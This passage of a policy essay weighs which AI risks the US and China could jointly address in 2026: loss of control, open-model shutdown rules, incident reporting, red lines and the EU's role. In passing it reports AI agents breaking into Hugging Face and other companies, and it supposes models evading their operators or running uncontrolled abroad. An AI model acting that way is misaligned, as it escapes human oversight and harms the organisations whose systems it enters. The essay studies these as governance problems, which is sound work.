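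Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI cooperation organisation, told the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many developing countries may share this concern. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' capacity to use AI, while most other groups put safety first.

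Both suspicions are reasonable given how computing power is divided. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Beijing would fear that a halt to adding computers would preserve this five-to-one American lead, while Washington would fear that China could secretly break the agreement and catch up while American companies waited. A general slowdown is therefore a poor first agreement between these two countries, whatever its merits for safety, whereas reporting incidents would barely affect the lead.

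Rules on loss of control could also favour one country's companies. Many leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep theirs on their own servers. A rule that every developer must always be able to shut down its model would suit the American companies, but it would effectively ban open models because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies. Fu called on countries to encourage open-source AI, so China would probably reject such a rule even though it supports human control in principle.

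Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued to the Council for open models, drawing on his company's experience. Roytburg reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, safeguards on closed American models stopped Delangue's team from using those models for defence, so the team used an open model from China. Delangue considers powerful AI itself less dangerous than the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few countries and everyone else.

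Negotiators could avoid much of this dispute by placing the duty on whoever runs a model. A Chinese hospital that used a downloaded model would then need to be able to switch off its own copy, and the original developer would not have to control every copy. But this rule would not cover a copy that someone had deliberately released or one that had spread by itself. The two governments could agree on the rule and still leave out the case that worries researchers most.

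### From a definition to something states can do

The speakers at the Security Council disagreed about open models but agreed that incident reporting needs to improve. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman wanted fast, accurate reports and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, and Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did. The day before, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had said the countries leading in AI must share information about emerging safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

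A common definition of an incident would help because countries cannot compare reports if they count different things. Bucknall and colleagues argue that such a definition could make national monitoring systems compatible. They add that a reporting protocol would have to specify what information goes to whom, and how serious an incident must be to be reported. The published wording on the US-China channel neither defines an incident nor specifies these reporting rules.

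The two governments announced the channel without a definition, but officials will still need one to know when to use it. The definition need not mention loss of control at first. A rule to call whenever a model enters a foreign government's systems without permission would cover both misuse and an agent acting by itself.

#### Red lines

Red lines are more ambitious. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed several. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Others concerned power-seeking, deception, cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. The list is valuable because the scientists could include both loss of control and misuse without having to rank them. It is also more specific than anything the US and Chinese governments have agreed to.

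A broader campaign launched in September 2025 urged governments to have red lines in place by the end of 2026. Its signatories warned that "meaningful human control" would become increasingly difficult, according to AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). They also suggested limits such as bans on AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, which China would find much harder to accept. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling on the countries that host AI development to agree on red lines, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

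The line on self-improvement shows how hard it would be to write these limits into an agreement. Developers already use AI to write code and do research on newer models, and TC260 says that AI shows early signs of recursive self-improvement. Depending on how self-improvement is defined, companies in both countries may already have crossed the line. If the limit allows self-improvement with human approval, a company could comply by having someone approve it without reviewing it.

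Inspectors would also struggle to check whether companies were following such a rule. They might confirm how much computing power a company had used, but not whether a model on a private server had altered its own training program. Bengio has proposed going further by licensing frontier AI, but governments would first have to agree on what a licensed developer must prove.

The other obstacle is political. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" attempts at a global scheme to control AI, and that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the United States and China disagree on whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left mainly to market forces.

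This objection applies much less to reporting than to red lines. The United States and China could each write the same definition into their own procedures without creating an international regulator. Bucknall and colleagues would call this coordination, because the two governments would pursue an agreed goal separately. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for incident reports. For red lines, a common definition would remove one obstacle but leave the harder ones, verification and American opposition.

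### How the other candidates compare

The fifth premise requires comparing loss of control with other subjects on which the United States and China might agree. Four are worth considering: non-state groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, AI-enabled cyberattacks, human control over decisions about nuclear and other major weapons, and a system for reporting incidents that is not limited to a specific risk.

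| Candidate | Do both governments recognise it? | Do their interests match? | Steps they have taken together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | China names it; US federal texts now in force do not | Yes for a global disaster; less so if one country bears the damage | Bletchley Declaration |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Yes | Yes, against terrorists and criminals | Weapons treaties older than modern AI; Bletchley Declaration on misuse |
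| AI-enabled cyberattack | Yes | Only in part, because both want the capability | Bletchley Declaration on misuse |
| Human decisions over major weapons | Yes | Yes for nuclear weapons; less clear for others | Nuclear understanding in 2024; Shenzhen in 2026, on the American account |
| Incident notification | No agreed risk needed | Mostly, though a report may mean admitting a failure | Channel announced in September 2026 |

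Governments recognize biological and chemical misuse as an AI risk more widely than loss of control. American officials test models for it, TC260 lists it, and China has opposed terrorists' use of AI since 2023. Amodei's proposals to the Council began with a narrow agreement on such misuse that he thought every country could support, followed by verification and incident notification. France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Governments can also build on existing weapons treaties.

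But a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would add little to existing law, since the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits states from developing them by any means. It is harder to stop criminals from getting help from a model. Joint testing of whether models give such help could require experts to exchange the dangerous knowledge they are trying to protect. Limits on what models can tell people would also revive the dispute over openness, because users can remove safeguards from open models.

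Cyberattacks are the weakest candidate for shared ground. Both governments fear them, and the break-in at Hugging Face made the danger obvious. But each wants its own intelligence services to have the best tools, and may suspect the other of using criminals as cover. An agreement to help each other against ransomware gangs might work, but one on testing models for hacking ability would show each side the other's strengths and weaknesses.

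Human control over the use of nuclear weapons has the best record of agreement. The US and Chinese governments affirmed it in 2024, which Bucknall and colleagues treat as an example of rivals acting together on a danger that neither can remove alone. Fu also told the Council that humans must keep the final say in military AI. Interests match less closely for conventional weapons, because a country with better autonomous drones has more to lose from restrictions. The 2024 commitment covers only nuclear weapons, so it would not have applied to the agents that broke into companies in 2026.

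Incident notification is a procedure, not a risk, but it has the advantage that both governments have publicly said they will do it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit still ended without a formal AI agreement. A notification channel also costs little and leaves each country free to develop AI as it likes. Its weakness is that a government could stay silent about its own companies' failures and claim they were not serious enough to report.

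The fifth premise is false if "most promising" means easiest to agree on. States have already agreed on more about nuclear decisions and incident notification than about loss of control, and they would argue less over whether biological misuse is a real danger. The premise is easier to defend if it means that an agreement on loss of control would add the most to what already exists. States have treaties against biological weapons and long experience of nuclear talks, but no guidance on what to do when an AI agent from one country is running uncontrolled in another.

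Given the two meanings, the United States and China could start by notifying each other of events that anyone can observe, such as a model entering a foreign network, and add loss of control as a category after handling a few cases. The German Marshall Fund similarly expected little from the September summit but thought that talks could lay the foundation for more serious coordination later. This gradual approach would not require Trump to endorse a risk he has mocked, or China to reveal how its models work. But it could stall at the first stage, leaving the two countries with a phone line for notifications and no agreement on the most dangerous cases.

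### What the EU can do between the two rivals

Unlike the US and China, the EU ties its definition of loss of control to binding central rules. Its most useful contribution may be the text of the Code of Practice, because Washington and Beijing could adapt the definition and reporting deadlines without accepting the rest of EU law. They would need to raise the threshold for a diplomatic warning, since few governments want to be notified every time a model ignores an instruction.

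The EU's AI Office can also demand information from both American and Chinese companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. If a Chinese model and an American model evaded their operators in similar ways, European officials might be the first to notice. They could publish anonymised findings that neither government would want to publish about its own companies. However, the Office has few staff, and the Code's early signatories included no major Chinese developer.

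At the UN dialogue in Geneva in July, the European Commission's Roberto Viola called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, according to Tanner and colleagues. Helping to provide that baseline is a sensible role for a third party, because the United States and China are more likely to trust test results that neither produced. France also showed that an EU member can put the subject on the Security Council's agenda, even if the permanent members then don't engage with each other's arguments.

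Yet Beijing has reason to doubt that the EU is neutral. In June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. China has its own grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The 29 countries that have agreed to establish it include no major Western democracy. If the EU proposed rules on loss of control, Chinese officials might see them as coming from the American side.

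The United States objects to the EU's rules for different reasons. The Trump administration rejects this kind of regulation, and most of the companies that face fines under them are American. American officials could also cite the EU's 16-month delay to its duties for high-risk systems as proof that even Europe finds its law too burdensome, although the delay does not affect the duties on loss of control.

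The EU therefore has little chance of brokering an agreement in its own name. It could do more by running its reporting system well and showing, over a year or two, how many incidents companies report and which parts of the definition cause disputes. American and Chinese negotiators could then borrow the wording that worked, which they would probably accept more easily if the EU did not ask for credit.
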